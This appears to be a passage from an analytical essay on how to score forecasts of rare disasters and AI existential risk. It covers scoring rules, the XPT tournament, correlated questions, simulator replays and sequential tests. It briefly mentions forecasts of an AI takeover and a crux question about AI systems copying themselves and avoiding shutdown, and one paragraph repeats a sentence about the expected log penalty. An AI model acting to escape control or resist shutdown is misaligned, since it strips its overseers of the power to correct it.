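A scoring rule can emphasise extremes without rewarding alarmists. For forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in a disaster, the continuous ranked probability score combines the scores on a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether deaths will exceed a thousand or a million. A weighted version gives more weight to the questions about high levels. It stays proper because the weights depend on the question, not the outcome, and we score every question whatever happens. When Lerch and colleagues counted only levels above the 95th percentile, their well-informed forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

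Weighted rules still need extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues ran another simulation with 100 outcomes per test, drawn from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. They compared a forecast that was half right about that tail with one whose tail was much too light. As they moved the emphasis further into the tail, the weighted tests stopped detecting the better forecast, and two of the three increasingly favoured the worse one. When no outcome falls in the emphasized region, the forecast with the lighter tail scores better, just as the lowest forecast of disaster scores best when no disaster has occurred.

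For yes-or-no questions about rare events, MacKay suggests a score that treats "yes" and "no" differently. A forecaster who reports q scores 1 − q if nothing happens and 1 − q + ln q if the event does. Suppose the right forecast for an earthquake is usually below one in a million, so a forecaster who reports it normally scores almost 1. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by almost 0.1 if there is no earthquake, but cuts the ln q penalty from 13.8 to 2.3 if there is one. Between those two forecasts, the higher one is better for someone who thinks the chance of an earthquake is above about 0.9%.

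This rule is a sensible way to pay someone to watch for disasters, but for low probabilities it is almost the same as the log score. Its expected score gap is p ln(p/q) + q − p, which is the approximation we used earlier for the log score when comparing F and G. Exposing G's floor therefore takes practically the same number of questions.

Scoring also can't test some features of a forecast at all. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no scoring function makes the true value of a quantity such as the extreme value index the unique best report. This index describes how quickly probability falls as outcomes get larger.

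Their proof mixes two distributions, one with a light tail and one with a heavy tail. Any positive share of the heavy-tailed distribution gives the mixture the heavy tail's index, because that distribution dominates far enough out. The difference in expected score between reporting "light" and reporting "heavy" changes linearly with that share. "Light" has the better expected score when the share is zero, and "heavy" does when it is one, so at some share in between the two reports have the same expected score, even though "heavy" is the only right answer there.

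Asking for the whole distribution doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb show that a forecast can have a completely wrong tail index and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses proper scoring rules to evaluate machine-learning predictions, lists this among its limitations, along with the large samples that rare events can require.

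The theorem doesn't apply to the probability of a single well-defined event, such as extinction by 2100, for which the Brier and log scores are strictly proper. It matters more when estimating the chance of an enormous disaster from the shape of a distribution fitted to smaller ones.

### A scoring rule that rewarded forecasts of zero

New scoring rules can also introduce errors. Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with the parimutuel gambling score, which works like a betting pool. On each question, every forecaster stakes one unit, split between "yes" and "no" according to their probabilities, and forecasters share the pot in proportion to what they staked on the actual outcome. Its inventors wanted a score that could handle missing forecasts and different kinds of forecast without a reference model.

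Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is proper for two forecasters competing directly, but improper for three or more. If the average forecast is m, the expected gain of someone who reports q is

(q − m)(p − m) / (m(1 − m)).

Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, and three forecasters say zero, 0.1% and 0.5%. Their average, 0.2%, is too high. The forecaster who says zero gains 0.0010 per question on average, twice as much as the one who is exactly right, and the third loses 0.0015. A forecaster can beat the truth by erring in the opposite direction from the average. The range of wrong forecasts that can do so grows with the number of competitors.

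Comparing each forecast separately with a common reference model, as some seismologists did, is also improper. In the example with 10,000 cells, when the reference was five times too high, this method almost never ranked the correct forecast above one that was three times too low.

Relative scores such as Metaculus' Peer score need not have this flaw. A forecaster cannot change other forecasters' log scores by changing their own forecast, so they still do best by reporting the probability they believe.

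### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Everything so far assumes that we know what happened. Paleka and colleagues show that if some questions resolve incorrectly, even the log score can favour a forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities over one who knows the truth. If a share η of outcomes is wrong, an event with a probability of one in a million will appear to happen with a frequency of about η. When true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best floor for a forecaster to adopt is

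2η / (1 + 2η).

If one outcome in 200 is wrong, this comes to about 1%, which is G's floor. In the long run, G overtakes F on the log score once more than about one outcome in 400 is wrong, and on the Brier score once more than about one in 300 is. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. At those rates, a longer record would only make G's undeserved lead more certain.

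Most of the damage comes from a few questions. Among 1,080 questions with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, an error rate of 1% would produce about 11 false reports of an event, alongside about five real ones. Checking those roughly 16 reports by hand would remove nearly all the error.

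## From short-run track records to risks in 2100

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until then. But if the people who forecast best over two or three years also tended to agree about the long run, that would be some reason to lean towards their view. To find out whether they do, the XPT's organisers asked many questions that would resolve soon alongside their questions about extinction.

### The first 38 questions

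By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between a median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile. This difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

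Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change rule does well on unlikely events for the same reason that the lowest forecast of a disaster scores best until one happens. It would also have predicted no extinction in any year, so its good score is not evidence about extinction. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

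The near-tie between experts and superforecasters may conceal real differences, because the experts expected faster technological change on several subjects but were right about only some. They gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters did to the AI progress that followed. But their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, against the superforecasters' $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Averaging over subjects lets the experts' advantage on AI cancel their disadvantage on climate technology, although only the AI questions have much to do with AI risk.

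The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest.

### How noise hides a correlation

This null result is weaker than it looks. A score over 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck dilutes any correlation between skill and beliefs about 2100. Statisticians call this attenuation. If luck is unrelated to those beliefs, the correlation we expect to observe is

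true correlation × √(share of the variance in scores that comes from skill).

We can estimate that share for a simplified tournament with 38 independent yes-or-no questions, although many of the XPT's questions asked for quantities. MacKay shows that if two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. Suppose each participant typically differs from the group's consensus by 10 percentage points. Over 38 questions, the standard deviation due to luck in a participant's average score, relative to the consensus, is then at most about 0.016. Suppose also that differences in skill move this relative score by 0.01. In MacKay's example, a forecaster who says 60% scores worse by that amount than one who knows that every probability is 50%.

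Skill then accounts for 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.016²), or about 28%, of the variance in scores. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of that share, 0.52, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. An observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true one from −0.29 to 0.29.

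The XPT's result therefore counts against a strong link between short-run accuracy and long-run views, but not against a modest one. On the same assumptions, it would take about 430 questions for the observed correlation to reach 90% of the true one.

Sorting people by score has the same weakness. The institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimate of risk by 2100. In the simplified tournament, only about half the people in the top quarter would belong there on skill. Singling out the winner is even less reliable. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with many contestants and around 100 questions, and found that the winner is less likely than one would expect to be among the few best forecasters. Middling forecasters usually far outnumber excellent ones, and only one of the middling group needs to be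 very lucky to finish first.

### Four AI benchmarks and effective sample size

The groups differed most clearly on the AI questions. Three were about benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

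| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, but the experts gave each one a higher probability. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the four ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That would be enough to change most people's minds about which group understood AI progress better.

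But the questions were not independent. Language models improved much faster than most people expected after the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, and the same improvement lifted all the scores. Suppose each group had really been asking itself one question, whether AI progress would be very fast, and would have expected all four outcomes if it was. The four results would then amount to a single event, and the ratio would be about 3 to 1, the typical value in the last column. (If every world with an Olympiad gold also contains the other three results, the right figure is the 3.7 in the last row.)

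To choose between 65 and 3, we would need to know each group's probability that all four would happen together. Multiplying the individual probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but presumably few participants would have endorsed such low numbers, because anyone who saw two of the results would have raised their forecasts for the other two. The true figure is therefore likely to be nearer 3 than 65. A full comparison would also include the other AI indicators among the 38 questions, since picking out the biggest surprises afterwards favours whichever group expected more change.

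Effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones we have. If every pair among n questions has a correlation of r, the average result has a variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would if the questions were independent. The effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.5, the four AI questions would count as 1.6 independent questions, and the ratio in the experts' favour would be roughly 5 to 1. Even a weak correlation matters a great deal when there are many questions. With a correlation of 0.05, 300 questions count as about 19, and a thousand count as just under 20. Adding more questions can never raise the count above 20, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows.

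That matters for the earlier calculation in which 300 questions were enough to separate a forecaster who always says 1% from one who always says one in a million. A correlation of 0.05 is strong for events with a probability of 1%, because if one of them happens, the chance of any other rises from 1% to about 6%. Disasters then come in clusters with long gaps between them. We can model this with an underlying rate that varies between periods around an average of 1%, with all 300 questions falling in the same period and sharing its rate. In a standard version of that model (the beta-binomial), the chance of seeing no event in 300 questions is about 58%, instead of 5%. A clean record would then favour the lower forecast by less than 2 to 1, instead of 20 to 1.

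Correlation between questions further weakens the XPT's null result. With a correlation of 0.05, 38 questions provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones. Under the assumptions of the simplified tournament, an observed correlation of zero between accuracy and long-run views would then be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.44 and 0.44.

Forecasters can exploit shared causes. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecasting system in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics and economics in 2025. An honest system would average over the two possible results of the presidential election. A system that assumed one result would have about an even chance of an excellent score on the whole set, and so a better chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event determines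 their scores. They add that some events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, affect almost every question people would ask.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another record of AI benchmark forecasts, from an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. In the first year, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. These results agree with the XPT's, but the two records overlap in time and subject, so Steinhardt's adds less evidence than an independent test would. Together, the records make it fairly likely that AI experts were better than superforecasters at forecasting benchmarks in those years.

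### Whether the skill carries over

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting benchmarks or elections doesn't make someone's estimate of extinction risk more credible. They ask us to imagine someone with an excellent record of calling elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. That record would not make us take the prediction any more seriously. They think existential risk from AI is so unlike anything people have forecast before that no record is evidence of skill at estimating it.

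This is a version of the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used to judge a new one, and usually several are possible. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. That could be classed with failed negotiations, with countries leaving international agreements, or with forced changes of currency. Someone judging a forecaster must also choose a reference class, and in the dispute over AI that choice largely determines whose record looks better. The experts have the better record if forecasts of AI extinction are classed with forecasts of AI progress, but if they are classed with forecasts of unprecedented disasters, most of which did not happen, whoever gave the lowest probabilities does better.

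The alien example is persuasive partly because the forecaster offers no evidence. Participants in the XPT wrote long explanations of their forecasts, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard these as speculation too. Their objection applies equally to low and high estimates. If it is right, a good record on elections is no reason to believe a forecast of either 10% or one in a million.

Researchers who run forecasting tournaments share some of these doubts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write of "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Hadshar notes limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI, to distant dates or to events unlike those in their track record.

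The best reply is that short-run and long-run AI forecasts, unlike forecasts about elections and aliens, come from the same model of the world. People who expect AI to improve slowly tend to give low probabilities to both a gold medal in 2025 and extinction by 2100, partly because of that expectation. When the medal comes earlier than they predicted, it is evidence against slow improvement, and so against both forecasts.

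How much this reply achieves depends on how much of the disagreement is about AI progress. We can make a rough estimate from the XPT's follow-up survey, which asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. If AI could cause extinction only in worlds where that assumption holds, dividing the forecasts that the same people made in the tournament by their forecasts in the survey gives the chance that each group implicitly gave to the assumption:

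| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Implied chance of general AI by 2070 | 23% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100 if general AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The groups disagreed by a factor of only 1.5 about whether the technology would arrive, and by a factor of six about what would happen if it did. These figures are crude because medians do not strictly multiply in this way, fewer than 25 experts answered, and the survey's conditional question counted extinction from any cause. But the factor of six is large enough that a good deal of error would not eliminate the disagreement.

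Benchmarks mainly test beliefs about when the technology will arrive. If rapid progress convinced the superforecasters that general AI was certain to arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction would rise from 0.225% to about 1%, still only about a sixth of the experts' estimate. The shared-model reply therefore works only for the smaller part of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the larger part, because no resolved question has yet tested whether a very capable AI system would escape human control, or whether it could kill nearly everyone if it did.

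It seems reasonable for fast progress to make people revise the second part too, since it leaves less time for safety research and suggests that their general picture of AI was wrong. But how far to revise is a matter of judgement, which the benchmark results can't determine.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another that put it at 0.12%. The participants worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would, on average, most change their beliefs about 2100. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. The answers could still change their beliefs when they come, but waiting months or years for a benchmark seems unlikely to close a gap of more than a hundredfold if most of the disagreement is about what happens after the benchmark.

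A final weakness is that the institute correlated short-run accuracy with how high people's estimates of long-run risk were, because nobody can yet measure how accurate those estimates were. Even if the XPT had found a strong correlation, with the best short-run forecasters all giving low estimates, we would still have to assume that their skill carries over to long-run forecasts before taking that as evidence of low risk.

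### What quiet years can show

More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, and some will be more informative than others. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. Both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, so the result of that question can hardly show which group is more accurate.

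We will almost certainly learn even less from the question about catastrophe. If none occurs by 2030, the likelihood ratio favoring the superforecasters' 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% will be the 1.003 to 1 mentioned earlier. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely to be right should then lower their confidence in the experts' figure from 50% to 49.9%. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 880 independent periods of the same length without a catastrophe, or about 7,000 years.

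Warnings about the next few years are easier to test, because they attach a larger probability to a shorter period. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

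Three uneventful years would be only weak evidence against a hypothetical forecaster who puts the three-year risk at 30%, compared with a sceptic who puts it at 1%. The sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the other forecaster gave it 70%, a ratio of 0.99/0.70, or 1.4. The table compares this with other pairs of forecasts, using 1% as a hypothetical sceptic's figure in the last three rows.

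| Event and period | Higher and lower forecast | Ratio for the lower forecast if nothing happens | Ratio for the higher forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 (XPT) | 0.35% and 0.01% | 1.003 | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 (XPT) | 5% and 0.73% | 1.04 | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 (XPT) | 12% and 2.13% | 1.11 | 5.6 |
| Takeover within one year | 10% and 1% | 1.10 | 10 |
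| Takeover within three years | 30% and 1% | 1.4 | 30 |
| Takeover within three years | 50% and 1% | 2.0 | 50 |

Three years without a catastrophe would be stronger evidence against a 30% forecast for that period than a whole century without one would be against the XPT experts' 12%. But someone who initially thought the 30% forecast and the 1% forecast equally likely to be right should still give the higher one a 41% chance afterwards. It would take nine independent warnings like this, none followed by a catastrophe, to reach a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast. One person repeating the warning every three years would need 27 years to accumulate nine, and they would not be independent if they all rested on the same theory.

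Christiano's coin-flip forecast also assumes that development continues at full speed. He hopes governments will slow it, and he thinks the risk would then be lower, though still very high. If they do slow it and no takeover follows, the forecast will not have been tested. People could even slow down because they took his warning seriously, and he would then look like a worse forecaster because it had been useful.

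Christiano's forecast of the technology is easier to check. He told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory. If a sceptic says 1%, one year at full speed without superintelligence would give a ratio of about 1.5 in the sceptic's favour. That is slightly higher than the ratio against the 30% forecast after three years without a takeover. If superintelligence did arrive, the ratio would be 33 to 1 in Christiano's favour, and people might still be able to act on the result. But like the XPT's benchmarks, this would test only forecasts of the technology's arrival, not forecasts of a takeover.

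### When nobody is left to keep score

Narayanan and Kapoor remark that forecasts of extinction are of course impossible to evaluate. Strictly, that is true of only one of the two outcomes. If humanity survives to 2030, anyone can score a forecast of extinction by 2030. If it doesn't, there is nobody to do the scoring. (Under the XPT's definition there could be up to 4,999 survivors, but they would probably have other priorities.)

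This breaks the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a probability of p and reports q. With probability 1 − p humanity survives, and the forecaster receives a log penalty of −ln(1 − q). With probability p it does not, and no penalty ever arrives. The expected penalty is therefore

−(1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is p and reports q. Nobody can impose a penalty after extinction, even the infinite one that the log score assigns to a forecast of zero, so the expected log penalty is −(1 − p) ln(1 − q). Whatever p is, this is smallest when q is zero. Someone who believes the risk is 3% expects a penalty of 0.03 for reporting 3% and none for reporting zero. The expected Brier score becomes (1 − p)q², which is also smallest at zero. The same is true of every strictly proper rule, because under all of them a lower forecast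 scores better when the event doesn't happen.

In a sense the scoring rule still works, but it rewards an accurate answer to a different question. It elicits the probability of extinction given that someone survives to check, which is zero.

When there is only some chance of a reckoning, the distortion is smaller. If the forecaster expects someone to score the forecast with probability s after a disaster, and with certainty otherwise, the best report is

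sp / (sp + 1 − p).

The previous section used the same formula to give disasters extra weight. Here the weight is less than one, so it pushes forecasts down instead of up. A forecaster who believes an extinction-level disaster has a 3% chance of happening, and sees a one-in-ten chance that anyone would score the forecasts afterwards, gets the best expected score by reporting 0.31%.

The incentive to forecast zero is not good evidence that low forecasts of extinction are dishonest. For years after 2030, the XPT avoided this incentive by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. For 2030 itself, saying zero would have reduced the log penalty by only 0.0002 for an expert who believed the median figure of 0.02%, and most people would forgo that for the sake of honesty or reputation. The incentive is a more serious problem for anyone reading the scores afterwards. A forecaster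 who says zero for an ordinary rare event loses the lead when the event first happens, but one who says zero for extinction never visibly loses it, because nobody would be left to read the rankings.

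## Ways to get more evidence than resolved questions give

Luck has affected every comparison so far because a question about the real world resolves only once, but we can rerun a simulated world to resolve the same question as often as we like.

### Replaying a simulated city

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a forecasting test for AI models. One of their three simulators was Micropolis, the open-source release of the 1989 city-building game SimCity. They ran 15 Micropolis cities without a mayor, paused each at game years 20 and 30, and wrote a report at each pause on the city's condition, history and disasters so far. They then continued each city from each pause 1,000 times, changing only the random numbers. If an event happened in 15 of the 1,000 replays, they took its true probability to be 1.5%.

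Twenty-four AI models read the reports and each answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the next three to ten game years. Since the true probabilities were nearly known, Lee and colleagues could calculate the expected score gap instead of estimating it from outcomes.

This design would quickly reveal the bias of forecaster G, who never goes below 1%. If an event has a true probability of 0.2%, as F correctly forecasts, it would occur in about two of a thousand replays. It would occur in about ten if G's 1% were right, so a thousand replays are usually enough to tell which forecast is correct. On real questions, the same comparison takes about a thousand questions below 1%.

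Replays are also fast. Ten game years in Micropolis take about 0.11 seconds on one processor core. Distinguishing a probability of one in a million from a far lower one takes about three million independent trials, as calculated earlier. In Micropolis, that many ten-year runs would take about four days on one core.

Lee and colleagues used 1,000 replays, so an event that never happened in them could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%, by the rule of three. They left 826 questions about such events out of their rare-event set, and when scoring rare events they treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. Their results therefore concern probabilities between about 0.1% and 5%, and cannot show whether a model's forecast of one in a million is right.

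### Why rare-event questions make forecasts look too high

The rare-event set contained 940 questions with true probabilities above zero and no higher than 5%. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but all 24 models overestimated, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%. Every model scored worse than a forecaster who always said 5%.

This is weaker evidence that AI models exaggerate rare risks than it seems, because Lee and colleagues chose the questions because their true probabilities were low. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's estimates can look too high on questions chosen this way.

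Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance in half the cities and a 39% chance in the other half, and forecasters can't tell from the reports which cities are which. The best forecast is 20% everywhere, and it is perfectly calibrated because the disaster happens 20% of the time overall. But if we keep only the questions with low true probabilities, we are left with the cities that have a 1% chance, and the forecast looks 20 times too high. In the other cities, the same forecast looks too low.

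Something like this happened in another of the simulators, the strategy game FreeCiv. Lee and colleagues calculated a base rate for each question by averaging the true probabilities of the same kind of question in other games. A forecaster who used these base rates would know how often such events happen, but nothing about the particular game.

| FreeCiv questions | Average true probability | Average base rate | Models' average forecast |
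|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events (up to 5%) | 2% | 17% | 21% |
| Middle range (5% to 95%) | 50% | 48% | 31% |

For the rare events, the base rates overestimated the true probabilities almost as much as the models did, so selection could explain most of the apparent exaggeration. In the middle range, the same models' forecasts were too low on average. They also contained little information about the true probabilities, with a correlation of only 0.19.

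The base rates also did badly on rare events in Micropolis, scoring about the same as a constant forecast of 12%. Sixteen of the 24 models beat the base rates, presumably by using information in the reports. More capable models also overestimated less, which could mean that they were less biased or that they were better at working out which cities were safe.

Models can also look poorly informed because they see only a written summary, while the replays start from the complete state of the simulator. Some of the models' error may therefore be unavoidable.

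The size of the bias also depended on the prompt. In a smaller experiment with eight models and five cities, the average overestimate of rare events was 15 percentage points when each prompt contained one question, and 7 points when it contained 50. Some of the difference may come from models copying the forecast of 0.65 that the prompt used to illustrate the answer format. GPT-5 Mini gave exactly that answer to about a quarter of the questions it received one at a time.

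A better test of exaggeration would group the questions by forecast instead of by true probability. We could take every question to which a model gave 1% or less and use the replays to measure how often those events happen. As in the earlier comparison of F and G, this selection is fair because it depends only on the forecasts.

Even so, the experiment weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of tail risks. The claim is nearly true for a single real-world record of ordinary length, but anyone who can rerun a world in a simulator could measure such an overestimate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

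It is uncertain whether a forecaster who exaggerates disasters in SimCity also exaggerates them elsewhere. Lee and colleagues give one example of an error that did carry over between settings. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. They exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time in FreeCiv at a horizon of 150 turns, and 82% of the time in historical records of US measles cases at a horizon of 20 weeks. The models therefore underestimated high outcomes in both settings, which is roughly the opposite of exaggerating rare disasters.

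Scores on the simulations also had strong rank correlations with two real-world rankings of AI forecasters (0.90 and 0.86) but a weak one with a third (0.37). Much of this agreement may reflect general ability. When Lee and colleagues controlled for general ability, none of the three correlations was distinguishable from zero.

So far this evidence is about AI models. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed in 2017 to test human forecasters similarly, by having them read reports of Civilization games and then rerunning the games. People who disagree about AI risk could take such a test, but it would show only how they judge rare events in a game.

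### Large automated records

AI forecasters can answer a great many questions about the real world, which we can't replay. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench collects AI systems' forecasts on new questions and compares them with superforecasters'. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 resolved ForecastBench forecasts on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

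Those forecasts covered only about 3,200 different questions, and as with Metaculus' record on AI, extra forecasts on the same question don't provide extra outcomes. About half the questions had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the unlikely outcome had a 2% chance on average in that half, we would expect about 32 surprises. By the earlier calculation, this is just enough to tell whether such forecasts are too high by a factor of two, if the questions are independent. It would not be enough to test forecasts of 0.1%.

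The record is also weaker evidence of the forecasters' own judgement than its size suggests, because ForecastBench shows most of them the market price. Its index gives a score of 50 to a forecaster who always answers 50%. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored about 70.9. A system that stays close to the market price repeats whatever errors the market makes about rare events, so if the price never goes below 1%, a system that copies it won't either.

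Dominus compared 527 entries with the price they had been shown. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, the median superforecaster and an AI system called Cassi were significantly better than the price. But about 90 entries could plausibly have been no better or worse than the price, and chance alone would put about two of those significantly ahead. Dominus still takes the two results somewhat seriously, because other people had singled out those entries before he ran the tests.

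### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

ForecastBench updates its rankings every night, and checking them repeatedly makes us more likely to mistake luck for skill. An ordinary significance test assumes that we decided in advance how many questions to score. If two forecasters are equally good and we test them once, we have a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a difference. If we test them at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if we keep checking indefinitely.

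Statisticians have developed tests that avoid this problem. Many of them use an e-process, which is like the money held by a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. The gambler starts with one dollar, never goes into debt, and gets odds that would be fair or worse if the hypothesis were true. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. We can therefore stop whenever we like and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if the gambler has reached 20 dollars.

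The likelihood ratio for forecasters A (1%) and B (one in a million) works in exactly this way. Suppose B is right. Each question without an event multiplies the ratio in A's favour by 0.99/0.999999, and each event multiplies it by 0.01/0.000001, or 10,000. The average multiplier is

0.999999 × (0.99/0.999999) + 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.

The bet is therefore fair if B is right, and the 20 to 1 threshold stays valid even if we check the ratio after every question.

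Monitoring can also save time. With a fixed sample, we needed 299 questions to separate A from B. If we instead stop as soon as either side reaches 20 to 1, we need only about 95 questions on average when A is right, because the first event is usually enough to reach that ratio. If B is right, we still need 299.

The likelihood ratio compares two exact forecasts, but we usually want to know which forecaster is more accurate when both are somewhat wrong. Henzi and Ziegel (2021) constructed an e-process for this in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*. It tests the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Choe and Ramdas (2021) object in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* that we rarely believe such a strong hypothesis in the first place. Rejecting it shows only that the second forecaster was better at some point, which is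 hardly surprising when two people work independently.

Choe and Ramdas instead test which forecaster has scored better on average so far. They also calculate a confidence interval for the average difference, which they can update after every question while keeping a 95% chance that all the intervals are correct. They make almost no assumptions about how the events arise. Their main method requires scores with a known limit, so it suits the Brier score better than the log score, but they offer alternatives for scores without one.

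A test on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with probabilities implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. Baseball games are close to even contests, and each question about a rare event would provide much less information.

The same approach can check one forecaster's calibration. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, designed such tests and found in simulations that they detected errors about as well as tests that require a fixed period. The sequential tests are therefore a sensible choice for anyone who tracks AI forecasters over several years and wants to publish results along the way.

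### Questions that resolve by 2030

More data on rare events in general may not help with forecasts of AI risk. Another approach is to look for events in the next few years whose outcomes would change people's forecasts for 2100.

The concerned and sceptical groups mentioned earlier, which put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12% respectively, were looking for such events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes their study as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group was 11 experts recommended by the study's funder and people in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks in 2023, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group a median of 31.

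The study called the questions it was looking for "cruxes". One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants' answers implied that a top crux would close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or about one percentage point out of 20.

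Even a dramatic finding can do little to bring two sides' forecasts of AI risk closer together. Good cruxes, the questions whose answers would do so, are hard to find for a mathematical reason. If a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, their present forecast is already the average of what they would say after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely they think each answer is, so they can't expect to move in either direction on average. If both sides also agree on how likely a "yes" is, they should expect the average gap afterwards to be the same as it is now. A question can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely a "yes" is, as well as about AI risk.

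The table gives an invented example in which the gap closes by about as much as in the study.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 60% | 20% |
| Risk by 2100 after a yes | 22% | 0.4% |
| Risk by 2100 after a no | 17% | 0.05% |
| Risk by 2100 now | 20% | 0.12% |

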